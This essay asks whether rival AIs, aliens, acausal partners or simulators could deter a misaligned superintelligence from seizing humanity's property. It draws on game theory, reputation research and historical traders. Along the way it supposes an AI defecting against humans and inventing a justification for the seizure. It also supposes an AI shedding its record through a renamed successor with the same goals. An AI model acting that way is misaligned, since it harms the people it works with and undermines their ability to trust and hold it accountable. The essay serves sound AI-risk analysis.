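# Whether Distant or Unseen AI Systems Could Deter an AI from Defecting

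## The argument and its parts

An advanced AI system that humans could no longer punish might still have a selfish reason to treat them well. Other powerful agents could learn how it had treated humans, or predict how it would, and refuse to deal with an AI that betrays those who cooperated with it. A few philosophers, economists and AI researchers have put forward versions of this argument since 2007, mostly in forum posts and draft manuscripts. The argument is part of the debate over misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those its makers intended. It addresses the worst case, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task) has nothing to fear from humans.

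Suppose such an AI has worked for some years under a mutually beneficial arrangement. People supply it with electricity and computers and let it keep part of what it earns, and it runs their factories and designs their medicines. The AI's goals do not include human welfare. It is now strong enough to take everything humans own, and no army or court could make it give anything back. Taking it all would be *defection*, which here means gaining by breaking an agreement or by harming a party that cooperated. The question is whether anything could make defection worse for the AI than continuing to cooperate.

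Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, think that humans could not deter an AI from defecting. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, they consider an AI that promises humans a share of the future while they can still shut it down. They expect it to break the promise once it is strong. They argue that human honour is an accident of how evolution shaped our species, and that training is unlikely to reproduce it in a machine. They also argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep the promise, since humans could do nothing to it.

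The argument from observers assumes only that the AI cares about its own goals and would rather not lose the help of others in reaching them. The AI need not care about humans or feel bound by its word. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), an open letter to a future AI, mostly assumes a reader that neither loves nor hates people and could use their atoms for something else. James Miller, an economist who signed the letter, starts from the same assumption in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023). He thinks humanity's best chance is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see a practical benefit in keeping humans and leaving them a small part of the universe's resources. He cautiously puts the odds of survival at ten to forty percent, based on his own judgement rather than a model.

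### Why the victim cannot enforce the bargain

Game theorists study betrayal with a simple model, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows their scores, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both players follow that reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Other numbers would work if they kept the order given in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* entry: the temptation to defect (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the lone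 cooperator's payoff (0). For repeated play, the entry adds that twice the reward must exceed the temptation plus the lone cooperator's payoff, as it does here (6 to 5). Otherwise the pair could do at least as well by taking turns betraying each other.

Repetition changes the calculation because players can reward or punish earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. If a partner cooperates until someone cheats and never again afterwards, cheating gains 2 points at once but loses 2 in every later round, when both sides defect and score 1 instead of 3. The cheat breaks even after one more round and is behind after two. Gentler strategies work too. Tit for tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, does well against a wide range of opponents.

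This argument depends on there being a next round. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can retaliate against a defection in it. Both therefore expect defection in the tenth round whatever they do in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the players don't know which round will be the last. Yudkowsky and Soares object that in real life the end is sometimes clear, because one party becomes so strong that the other will never be able to retaliate. They write that European powers were in that position when they drove Native Americans off land that treaties had left to them.

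The AI in the running case is in an even stronger position, because it chooses which round is the last. Once it has taken everything, humans have nothing left to trade, so they cannot even refuse to trade with it. Defection gives the AI a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, and the victims can do nothing to reduce the 5. That leaves *third-party punishment*, in which someone other than the victim penalizes the defector, for example by declining to do business with it. The AI's *reputation*, which is what others believe about how it will act based on its record, would have to deter defection as the victim's retaliation does in an ordinary repeated game.

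The treaty case also shows that third parties can be numerous and still fail to deter defection. The European powers had plenty of third parties to deal with, but as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, whatever damage they expected to their reputations did not stop them. None had a spotless reputation to lose, and few of the states whose opinion counted seem to have minded much.

### Four kinds of observer

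An *observer* here is any agent other than the victim that may learn of a defection, or correctly predict it, and respond. Writers have proposed four kinds, which differ considerably in how they would learn of a defection and how their penalty would reach the defector.

The most familiar candidates are other AI systems on Earth, built by a rival company or another country. If the AI in the running example has to share the planet with them, it may want to trade, and Miller and colleagues argue that the other systems could take the seizure of human property as a sign that their own property is unsafe. Miller and colleagues also raise the possibility that another group of humans has built an AI that shares human values and is staying hidden. A stranger suggestion involves agents that the AI itself creates. Because signals travel no faster than light, the AI would have only loose control over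 its distant offshoots, whose goals might drift from its own, so it might prefer to live under a rule that nobody eliminates their creator.

The AI might also meet alien civilisations, or AIs they have built, as it spreads through space. They could judge it by whether it still has humans with it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* relies on this evidence of restraint. They could also judge it by radio signals that left Earth before the takeover. The meeting might be millions of years away.

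The AI will never meet some agents. They may be too far away for light ever to cross the gap, or they may live in another branch of a multiverse, if there is one. These agents and the AI cannot observe each other, so they can only predict what the other will do. The LessWrong forum's entry on *Acausal trade* describes how two such agents might still trade, with each working out what the other wants and doing it, though they cannot communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Miller and colleagues imagine humans who survived in another branch and build many AIs to learn what such minds would like done there. These humans then grant the wishes only of AIs that would have kept humanity alive, so an AI that defected would lose a favour in a branch it never sees.

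The last group of observers is the operators of a simulation. The AI's whole world might be a computer program that somebody runs to see how the AI behaves when it thinks it can get away with anything. These operators would have a better view of the AI than any other observer, and could end it by stopping the program.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, groups most of these observers under the name "cosmic host", meaning whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He describes how a host could influence regions it does not control. In the places it does control, it shapes things that distant actors care about, and it bases what it does there on its model of how those actors behave. Bostrom, a philosopher, is asking what sort of superintelligence humans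 ought to build. He does not predict that a misaligned one would hold back, so his manuscript is a source for the argument's observers more than for its conclusion.

Only the part of the argument about agents the AI never meets is strictly "acausal", though people often use the word for the whole argument. Rival AIs and aliens would act through ordinary cause and effect. They would see evidence of the seizure and respond to it, as customers do when they learn that a shopkeeper has cheated someone. The 2026 essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* makes the same distinction, separating civilisations in contact from those that can only infer each other's behaviour. It adds a third case, in which neither contact nor reliable inference is possible, so deterrence is impossible too.

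Threats that rely on simulations can be causal or acausal. If an AI really is in a simulation, the threat is causal, because the operators see what it does and can switch it off. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) recounts a promise Rolf Nelson made in 2007 that if humanity succeeded in building a friendly AI, that AI would run copies of the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, and would switch off any copy that destroyed its simulated humans. A real rogue could not tell whether it was one of the copies, so from its own perspective it would be weighing an ordinary risk of being shut down. But the friendly AI's influence on the real rogue is acausal, because the friendly AI belongs to a history in which the rogue never came to power and could never physically affect it.

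Some schemes combine causal and acausal elements. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes broadcasting a warning into space that any AI humans successfully align will treat any AI it meets as an enemy if that AI does not share the values of those who created it. If other civilisations adopt the same policy, the hope is that a misaligned AI from Earth will fear them. The author concedes that the plan is "not entirely acausal", since someone has to send the message, and suspects that it could be adapted for AI developers on Earth, who are much easier to reach.

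### Where the argument came from

Nelson's promise, posted to a mailing list, is among the earliest versions. At about the same time, J. Storrs Hall opened a book on machine conscience with a letter in which he urged future AIs to keep their consciences, because these would help them cooperate with other AIs. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written in 2011 or 2012, a newborn superintelligence bargains with its own model of an older one. In 2014 Bostrom proposed giving an AI the goal of following the lead of hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse. Turchin gathered around forty arguments for sparing humanity into a manuscript that he was still revising in September 2021, and the open letter by Miller and colleagues followed in March 2023. Bostrom's manuscript on the cosmic host dates from 2024, and by 2026 other writers were challenging its assumptions.

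### The chain of conditions

Whichever observer one has in mind, it can deter the AI only if five things hold:

1. The observer exists.
2. It learns of the defection, or correctly predicts it.
3. It draws a bad inference, for instance that the AI would cheat the observer as well.
4. It is willing and able to impose a penalty.
5. The penalty outweighs what the AI gains by defecting.

What counts at each step is the AI's own estimate. Aliens need not exist for the fear of them to work, and Turchin asks for no more than the possibility that someone is watching. The first four conditions can therefore be written as probabilities, each assuming that the ones before it hold. If *L* is the loss the AI would suffer and *G* its gain from defecting, it has reason to hold back when

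*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *L* > *G*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *G* is 2 points, the difference between 5 and 3. If the AI gives each of the four conditions an even chance, the product is one in sixteen, and the penalty has to exceed 32 points. If it is sure of the other three conditions but puts the chance that the news will get out at one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 200 points. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a few modest doubts can greatly increase the penalty needed, and that one very unlikely condition can defeat the argument even when the others hold.

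Having several kinds of observer strengthens deterrence, because their expected penalties add together. But an observer that admired ruthlessness, or a simulator that was selecting for it, would weaken deterrence by giving the AI a reason to defect.

Proponents mostly respond to the arithmetic by arguing that *G* is tiny. Turchin suggests that an AI could look after humanity with a millionth of its resources, which would be the energy of 100,000 stars if the AI commanded a galaxy. That is persuasive for an AI that already has a galaxy, but the AI in the running case has only a share of one planet so far, and humans own most of the rest. Sparing human lives is also a much smaller concession than leaving human property alone. An AI could keep every person alive and still take everything they have, so an estimate of what it would give up to let humans survive is not enough to establish what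 it would give up by keeping the agreement.

The third condition has drawn the most direct challenge. One reader answered the open letter in the role of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with squiggles, and asked why other unfriendly AIs should trust it less in their own dealings because of what it had done to humans. The list also leaves implicit that the AI has to know what the observers would object to, since a penalty it does not foresee cannot influence its choice. *What can we say about the cosmic host* places this requirement last in a series of assumptions it finds in Bostrom's manuscript, each building on the ones before. Even if advanced civilisations are rational, can coordinate and have stable preferences about what others do, a superintelligence must still be able to discover those preferences.

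## How strangers can enforce cooperation through reputation

Economists and biologists have worked out when the threat of losing future partners can replace retaliation by the victim. They had villagers, merchants and animals in mind, but their results apply to any agent that wants something from others. The results can also be used to calculate how patient agents must be, and how much information they need, for deterrence to work.

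### From one partner to many

The simplest case has two players who keep meeting. Let *T*, *R* and *P* stand for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which were 5, 3 and 1. Each player has a *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a benefit one round later relative to the same benefit now. A player with a δ of 0.9 values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that at 0.81. A chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience, so a perfectly patient player who sees a one in ten chance of the game ending after each round also acts as if δ were 0.9.

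Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns *R* in every round. Because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), that income is worth *R*/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects earns *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

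With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the 2 points lost in each later round are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points today, which equals the 2 points gained by cheating.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the same condition for groups of any size. The gain from cheating must be no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later period. The number of players does not appear in the condition, so a million people need no more patience than two, as long as everyone sees every move. Wolitzky considers that assumption extreme for a large group.

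In the running case, the loss has to come from the AI's other partners. Let *g* be its one-time gain, *ℓ* what it loses in each later period if all its future partners refuse to deal with it, and *q* the chance that word spreads to them. The expected loss is *qℓ* in every later period, so the AI has reason to hold back if

*g* ≤ *q*δ*ℓ*/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *qℓ*).

If *g* and *ℓ* are both 2 and word is certain to spread, this gives 0.5 again, so the threat from strangers is as strong as the threat from a permanent partner. The table shows what happens as word becomes less likely to spread. Its last column expresses the discount factor as an interest rate, the return per period that would make the AI indifferent between a benefit now and a larger one later.

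| Chance that word spreads (*q*) | Lowest δ that deters | Highest interest rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |

These figures are more demanding when periods are longer. An AI that trades every day could easily have a δ of 0.91 from one day to the next, since anything lower would mean caring almost nothing about next month. If its next chance to trade is a thousand years away, the same δ requires extraordinary patience. The lowest δ that deters defection also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.84, if word is certain to spread but the refusals begin only after ten periods.

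### Strangers who see only their own dealings

The formula takes *q* as given. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, asked whether a community could enforce cooperation if nobody passed on any news. Both studied a population whose members meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, players do not recognise their partners and know nothing about what happens in other pairs.

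Kandori showed that such a population can still cooperate if its members are patient enough. Everyone cooperates until they see a defection, and from then on they defect against everyone. A cheat therefore turns its partner into a defector, who turns the next partner into one, and so on until someone defects against the original cheat. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, a rate that would reach a million players in about twenty rounds.

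The scheme's weakness is that people may not want to carry out the punishment. Somebody who has just seen the first defection knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and would do better to keep cooperating and slow the spread. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, a lecture on community enforcement, that Kandori proved players will defect in turn if the loss from cooperating with a defector is large enough, since they then want to protect themselves. But the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. A single mistake can also end cooperation everywhere.

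Ellison solved much of this problem by making the punishment milder. In his first version, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, they all forgive past defections and cooperate again. The chance of forgiveness can be set so that a player who has seen no defection is just indifferent between cheating and cooperating. A player who has seen one then prefers to defect, because one more defector makes less difference when several players are already defecting. Ellison also showed that patient players can sustain cooperation without the random number. They can treat rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on as one game, and rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on as another, so that a defection in one game affects only every hundredth round. Cooperation also survives a small rate of independent mistakes.

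These results suggest that an AI might have to fear agents who know nothing about it. However, Wolitzky describes later work with Takuo Sugaya that makes this much less likely in a large population. They added a small chance that any player is a committed defector, who always defects. However small that chance and however patient the other players, average payoffs in a large enough population fall almost to the level of universal defection. The number of committed defectors in a large population varies by chance, so one more makes almost no difference to how everyone else behaves. A rational player who always defects looks like one more committed defector, and so has little to fear.

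Recognising one's partners is not enough to sustain cooperation if each pair rarely meets. A player learns only one fact about one partner each round, and that information stops being useful before the player can learn about everyone. If partners first gossip, telling each other what they know about everyone else, the information each player receives grows with the population, and patient players can cooperate again.

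If every player carries an accurate public label, enforcement can be even more precise. Kandori proved a folk theorem for this case, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. After a player defects, its label might record how many more rounds others should refuse to cooperate with it. The punishment then falls only on the defector and ends after a fixed time, so a mistake does no lasting damage. However, someone has to keep the labels accurate.

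Buyers and sellers on eBay often deal with each other only once, but its ratings system warns later customers about a bad seller. Wolitzky describes two problems with such systems. The first is that a user with a poor record can leave and return under a new name, so no penalty can leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to give newcomers unfavourable terms until they have earned better ones. (Whether an AI system has a lasting identity that a record could attach to is a separate question.) The second problem is that users may not report honestly. Gary Bolton and colleagues found that in 2006 and 2007 eBay sellers often waited for a buyer's rating before giving their own, especially when both ratings were negative, which suggests retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

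An AI dealing with a handful of rivals on Earth would be in something like the two-player case, because each rival would meet it often and could keep its own record of how the AI behaved. If the AI instead faced a very large number of scattered civilisations, some of them probably ruthless, the threat of punishment would depend on them telling one another who had defected.

### Telling a defector from a punisher

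Biologists call it *indirect reciprocity* when one agent helps another and someone else later returns the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, review models in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a stranger a benefit *b*, and the two never meet again. Help can persist if

*q* > *c*/*b*,

where *q* is now the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. They first published this rule in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

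The rule follows from a simplified case in which everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused others. Someone who follows this policy gives and receives help, for a net gain of *b* − *c* per round. Someone who never helps loses nothing but receives *b* only from donors who don't know their record, for an average gain of (1 − *q*)*b*. The helper does better when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. If the donor loses 2 points by helping and the recipient gains 20, donors need to know the record more than one time in ten. If the recipient gains only 3 points, they need to know it more than two times in three.

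The rule contains no discount factor, because the saving from refusing to help comes round as often as the penalty does. That makes it a better guide to the running case than the one-time gain assumed earlier. Factories and power stations that the AI seizes will go on producing for it year after year. If it gains *g* in every period instead of once, the same factor of 1/(1 − δ) multiplies both the gain and the loss, and the condition shrinks to

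*g* ≤ *q*δ*ℓ*.

If *g* and *ℓ* are equal, this condition can hold only if *q* and δ are both exactly 1. If word of the theft has a one in ten chance of spreading, deterrence requires that the AI lose more than ten times as much in trade each year as it earns from the seized property. Patience helps much less to deter a theft that brings in income forever than one that brings a single gain.

The rule also assumes that observers judge refusals correctly. If they count every refusal to help against the person who refuses, then refusing to help a known cheat damages one's own reputation, and a self-interested person has reason to help the cheat anyway. Nowak and Sigmund report that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined 4,096 simple strategies that sort everyone into good and bad. Each strategy combined one of 256 ways of judging a donor with one of 16 ways of deciding whether to help. Only eight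 both maintained cooperation and, under certain conditions, resisted invasion by other strategies. All eight distinguish a justified refusal, in which a good donor declines to help a bad recipient, from an unjustified one.

To judge whether a refusal to help was justified, an observer has to know the recipient's record, and to trust that record it has to know how the recipient's own partners had behaved. Mistakes do limited harm as long as all observers share the same opinion of each participant. If they form their opinions separately, one may see a refusal as justified punishment while another sees it as cheating, and cooperation can break down.

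An AI that had seized human property would have a strong incentive to make the seizure look justified. It could say that humans had been preparing to shut it down or had broken the agreement first, and a distant observer would need a reliable record of what both sides had done to judge the claim. A rival AI that refused to trade with it would face a milder version of this problem, since its other partners might mistake the refusal for bad faith.

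Experiments suggest that people find these judgements hard too. In the usual design, anonymous players start with some money and repeatedly choose whether to pay for a gift to someone who can never repay them. In one series, the experimenters gave players no information, the recipient's last decision, or both that decision and the record of the person it had affected. Nowak and Sigmund report that players gave more when they knew more. But players who had justifiably refused to help a defector tended to be more generous in the next round, as if to make up for it. They apparently did not expect others to see that the refusal was justified.

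### Merchants, villagers and governments

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports and could not see what the agents did with them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants deterred cheating by sharing information about agents, so an agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose the business of the others.

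His evidence comes from papers that a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept because they might contain the name of God. In a later defence of his account, *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), he counts 818 published documents about the affairs of known traders. Most are letters, but 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents. After people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, he complained that nobody had been so widely repudiated. After a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, Yaḥyā wrote that people who owed him money were withholding it. Khallūf ben Mūsā sold another merchant's pepper for less than his own and shared the profit from his own with that merchant, though no law required it.

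Greif also explains why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so hiring him is a bad risk. Self-interest is therefore enough to sustain the boycott, as long as each merchant expects the others to join it.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011). They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with distant agents. They accept, though, that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped with enforcement. Much of the dispute is about how to read individual letters. For example, Edwards and Ogilvie took the word "court" in Abūn's letter to mean a court of law, but Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*,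 could refer to any place where people gathered. He adds that Yaḥyā's accuser appealed to a court several times without result and then threatened to publicise the affair among Jewish communities "in east and west".

In his reply, Greif also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who in his view relied more on courts and two-party relationships. Among traders who appear repeatedly in the records, 71 percent of the Maghribis were both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in twelfth-century Genoa. This fits his theory, because an agent who is also a merchant has capital that others can withhold if he cheats. About 15 percent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' behavior, while a historian of sixteenth-century Genoa found no such content in thousands of letters. Five centuries separate the two sets of letters, which weakens this second comparison.

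Greif's argument that reputation mattered is stronger than his critics' argument against it, and they partly concede the point. It is less clear that reputation could have enforced cooperation without courts. Greif says that courts made misconduct public, helped to define it and settled some disputes that might otherwise have led to costly boycotts. If an AI were too powerful for any human court to punish, a boycott would be the only penalty it faced. Debtors could also punish Yaḥyā by keeping money they owed him, but if an AI had taken control of its own supplies, its partners might have very little to withhold.

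The Maghribi evidence also concerns traders who cheated members of their own group, and research in western Kenya suggests that sanctions are weaker across groups. Wolitzky describes a study of school committee minutes there by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty. Committees in more ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and their schools were worse funded. Miguel and Gugerty's explanation is that people can share information and apply sanctions within an ethnic group but not across groups. If advanced AI systems formed a trading community of their own, they might likewise punish an AI that cheated a member and ignore one that robbed humans.

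Governments that borrow abroad are closer to the running case, because a foreign lender usually has no court that can force a state to pay. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of this lending in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). New borrowers paid higher interest rates than established ones, and their rates fell as they built up a record of repayment. Tomz found little evidence that governments repaid because of gunboats or trade sanctions. Lenders also took circumstances into account, so a default in good times hurt a government's reputation more than one in a crisis, and a government that kept paying through a crisis could improve its reputation.

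This is good evidence that reputation can restrain an agent whom nobody can compel. The lenders refused loans or charged more because they expected to lose money, so they didn't need to be angry or public-spirited. But the governments wanted to borrow again from investors much like those they might have cheated, whereas an AI that robs humans harms one kind of partner and hopes to trade with another. A rival AI would have to decide whether an AI that robbed humans would also rob it.

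### Fear of punishers nobody can see

Merchants and lenders know that their partners exist, but the AI could at most suspect that some of the observers in the argument do, such as the operators of a simulation. The nearest human parallel is belief in gods who watch and punish. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues studied this belief in *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), with 591 people from eight communities in places as different as Siberia, Tanzania, Fiji and Brazil.

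Each participant sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with sides in two colours. For each coin, they mentally chose a cup and then rolled the die. If one colour came up, they were supposed to put the coin in the cup they had chosen, and if the other came up, in the other cup. Nobody else knew which cup they had chosen, so they could cheat on any roll without risk, but honest players would average 15 coins in each cup. In one game, the cups belonged to the player and a distant stranger of the same religion. In another, they belonged to a local believer and a distant one. People who said their god punished more and knew more about people's thoughts and deeds gave more coins to the distant stranger.

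The result is consistent with the idea that an unseen punisher can restrain people who are certain no human will find out. But the researchers measured the players' beliefs rather than assigning them, so something else about the more devout players or their upbringing may have made them fairer. The temptation was also far smaller than the one the AI faces.

In "watching eyes" experiments, researchers put a picture of eyes near people who are deciding whether to give money, drop litter or cheat, and compare them with people who see flowers or nothing. The results are mixed. Daniel Nettle and colleagues (2013) combined several experiments in which people divided money with a stranger, and found that eyes made people more likely to give something but didn't raise the average gift. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled a larger set of studies and found no reliable effect on either the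 likelihood of giving or the average gift. Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) looked at antisocial behaviour instead, and estimated that eyes reduced it by about a third.

Even a large effect would be weak evidence about an AI. A printed pair of eyes cannot see or report anybody, so a person who behaves better in front of one is reacting out of habit or instinct. Humans evolved in small groups where someone was often watching and people with a bad reputation could lose food and allies, so it was safer to feel watched too often than too seldom. Many players in the giving experiments also gave when they knew nobody would hear of it, which suggests that people have motives to cooperate besides fear for their reputation. An AI with a different history need not share any of these reactions, just as Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it need not share human honour. The historical evidence on merchants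 and borrowers applies better to AIs because it depends on agents protecting their own interests, though those agents were also human.

### What the theorems assume

The models differ in detail, but a reputation strong enough to deter the AI would need roughly the following.

1. Dealings with others continue, with no last round that the AI can foresee, and it gives enough weight to the later ones.
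2. The AI still needs partners after it defects. In all these models a cheat goes into the next round no stronger than before, whereas an AI that has seized the world's factories may be able to do without trade.
3. Future partners can recognise the defector, so that its record follows it.
4. Accurate news reaches enough of those partners, and reaches them soon enough for the loss to matter.
5. They agree on what counts as a defection, including when the victim is human, and can tell it from a justified refusal.
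6. Each of them does better by refusing to deal with the defector than by dealing with it. Whether real observers would be willing to refuse is a further question.
7. Mistakes and committed defectors are rare, or information is good enough to separate them from everyone else.
8. Each agent expects the others to follow the same rule. Universal defection is also a stable outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the theorems establish only that patient agents could sustain cooperation. They do not establish that a group of AIs or civilisations would arrive at it.

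## What it takes for an AI system to have a reputation

Maghribi traders could boycott an agent who had cheated only if they recognized him when he next looked for work. It is less clear what would count as the same AI. An AI's operators, or the AI itself, can copy it, retrain it, merge it with another system or replace it with a successor. After any of these changes, a future partner has to decide whether the old record still applies.

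### What a record attaches to

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once, each called an *instance*. Suppose one instance, negotiating for a supplier, takes a customer's deposit and delivers nothing. The customer could hold this against any of the following.

| What carries the record | Why it might predict future conduct | Weakness |
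|---|---|---|
| The instance | It made the promise and broke it | It may stop running when its task ends |
| The weights | Copies with the same weights tend to behave alike | Retraining changes them |
| The model family | Related models share data and training methods | Similar training can still produce different conduct |
| The developer | It decides how to train its models and which to withdraw | It has no say over an AI that has overpowered it |
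| The goals | They can persist through copying and retraining | Outsiders cannot see them directly |

An AI system's weights are a good starting point for predicting its conduct. If one copy steals a deposit, that is much stronger evidence about other copies with the same weights than one merchant's theft is about another merchant. If an AI with a bad record merges with one that has a good record, neither record is a reliable guide to what the new system will do.

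To deter an AI, the penalty must also harm something it cares about. An instance that will shut down in an hour loses nothing from a boycott next year, unless it wants its copies or successors to do well. If it cares about its goals, a boycott would hurt it by hampering whatever system went on pursuing them. But if a successor with the same goals and a clean record can trade in its place, boycotting the original does little to hinder those goals. Observers would need to hold the original's record against any system with the same goals, and unless they can inspect the systems' workings, they have to guess those goals from names, owners and past behaviour.

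### Shedding a bad record

Suppose the AI in the running case has seized everything humans own, and a rival refuses to trade with it. The AI trains a new system with the same goals, gives it a different name and manner, transfers some factories to it and sends it to the rival as a newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can freely change identity like this. They had internet users in mind, including a woman who invented illnesses in online support groups and moved to a new group each time the members found her out.

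In one model, players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who has just broken the rules. If players can change names whenever they like, that rule fails because a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, earning 2 points every round while honest players earn 1.

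Players can still discourage cheaters from returning under new identities by treating newcomers worse than established players. Veterans with a clean history cooperate with one another but sometimes defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. In practice, the treatment can be milder. When strangers traded cards from the game Magic online, the person without a record had to send theirs first. A rival AI could likewise require an unknown system to deliver before paying it.

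Requiring dues from newcomers lowers the average payoff because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. If one player in ten leaves each round, veterans have to defect against newcomers a little under 60 percent of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 point a round to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement gives a noticeably higher average payoff.

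The 5 percent loss depends on how much a cheat can gain. In the model the gain is 1 point, so a newcomer has to expect to lose slightly more than 1 point in dues. If the gain were everything humans own, the dues would have to be worth about as much, and hardly any honest newcomer could give that up.

Entry fees have a similar problem when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points, and the rich care about money only a hundredth as much as the poor. A fee large enough to lower a rich player's score by 1 point would lower a poor player's by 100, so the poor would stay out. An AI that had taken over the world's factories would be an extreme case of a rich player.

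Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for each area of activity, using encryption so that even the intermediary cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. People keep their privacy but cannot start again with a clean record. The scheme works because the intermediary can check whether it has already served someone. But if an AI produced a thousand copies or successors and each asked for an identifier, the intermediary would have to decide how many counted as new.

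Others might still recognize the AI by its property after it changed its identity. A rival on Earth would know that humans had owned certain mines and power stations, and could refuse to deal with any system that now controlled them. Changing identity would work better if the observer was too far away to trace the property, or if the AI did not need to bring any of it to the deal.

### When every AI shares the blame

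Partners who cannot tell one AI from another might judge all of them by their average conduct. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how countries, professions and firms come to be judged this way. In each round, an agent meets a new partner, who offers it either a job that requires trust or a less valuable job in which cheating does less harm. Some agents never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they gain from it. Partners may not discover an agent's past cheating, so they also consider how the whole group behaves.

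The same group can end up either trusted or distrusted. In an invented example, a group of 100 agents has 20 who never cheat, 20 who always cheat and 60 opportunists, and a cheat's record looks clean 55 percent of the time. If the opportunists behave well, 91 agents look clean (80 honest ones and 11 cheats), so an agent with a clean record is honest 88 percent of the time. If the opportunists cheat, 64 look clean but only 20 of them are honest, or 31 percent. A partner who needs better than even odds of honesty will offer a job that requires trust only in the first case. Opportunists may then have reason to protect their records, but if no one offers the job, a clean record brings them no benefit and they may as well cheat. These numbers satisfy the conditions Tirole gives for trust and distrust to be possible in the same group, provided that a single act of cheating gains little.

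Tirole also shows that one bad episode can ruin a group's reputation permanently. In his model, if an unusual temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once, those agents go on cheating because their records are already damaged. New agents arrive with clean records, but partners cannot tell how long an agent has been around, so they suspect the newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers gain nothing by behaving well and start cheating, so partners suspect the next generation as well. This outcome depends on how quickly agents are replaced and how much they care about the future.

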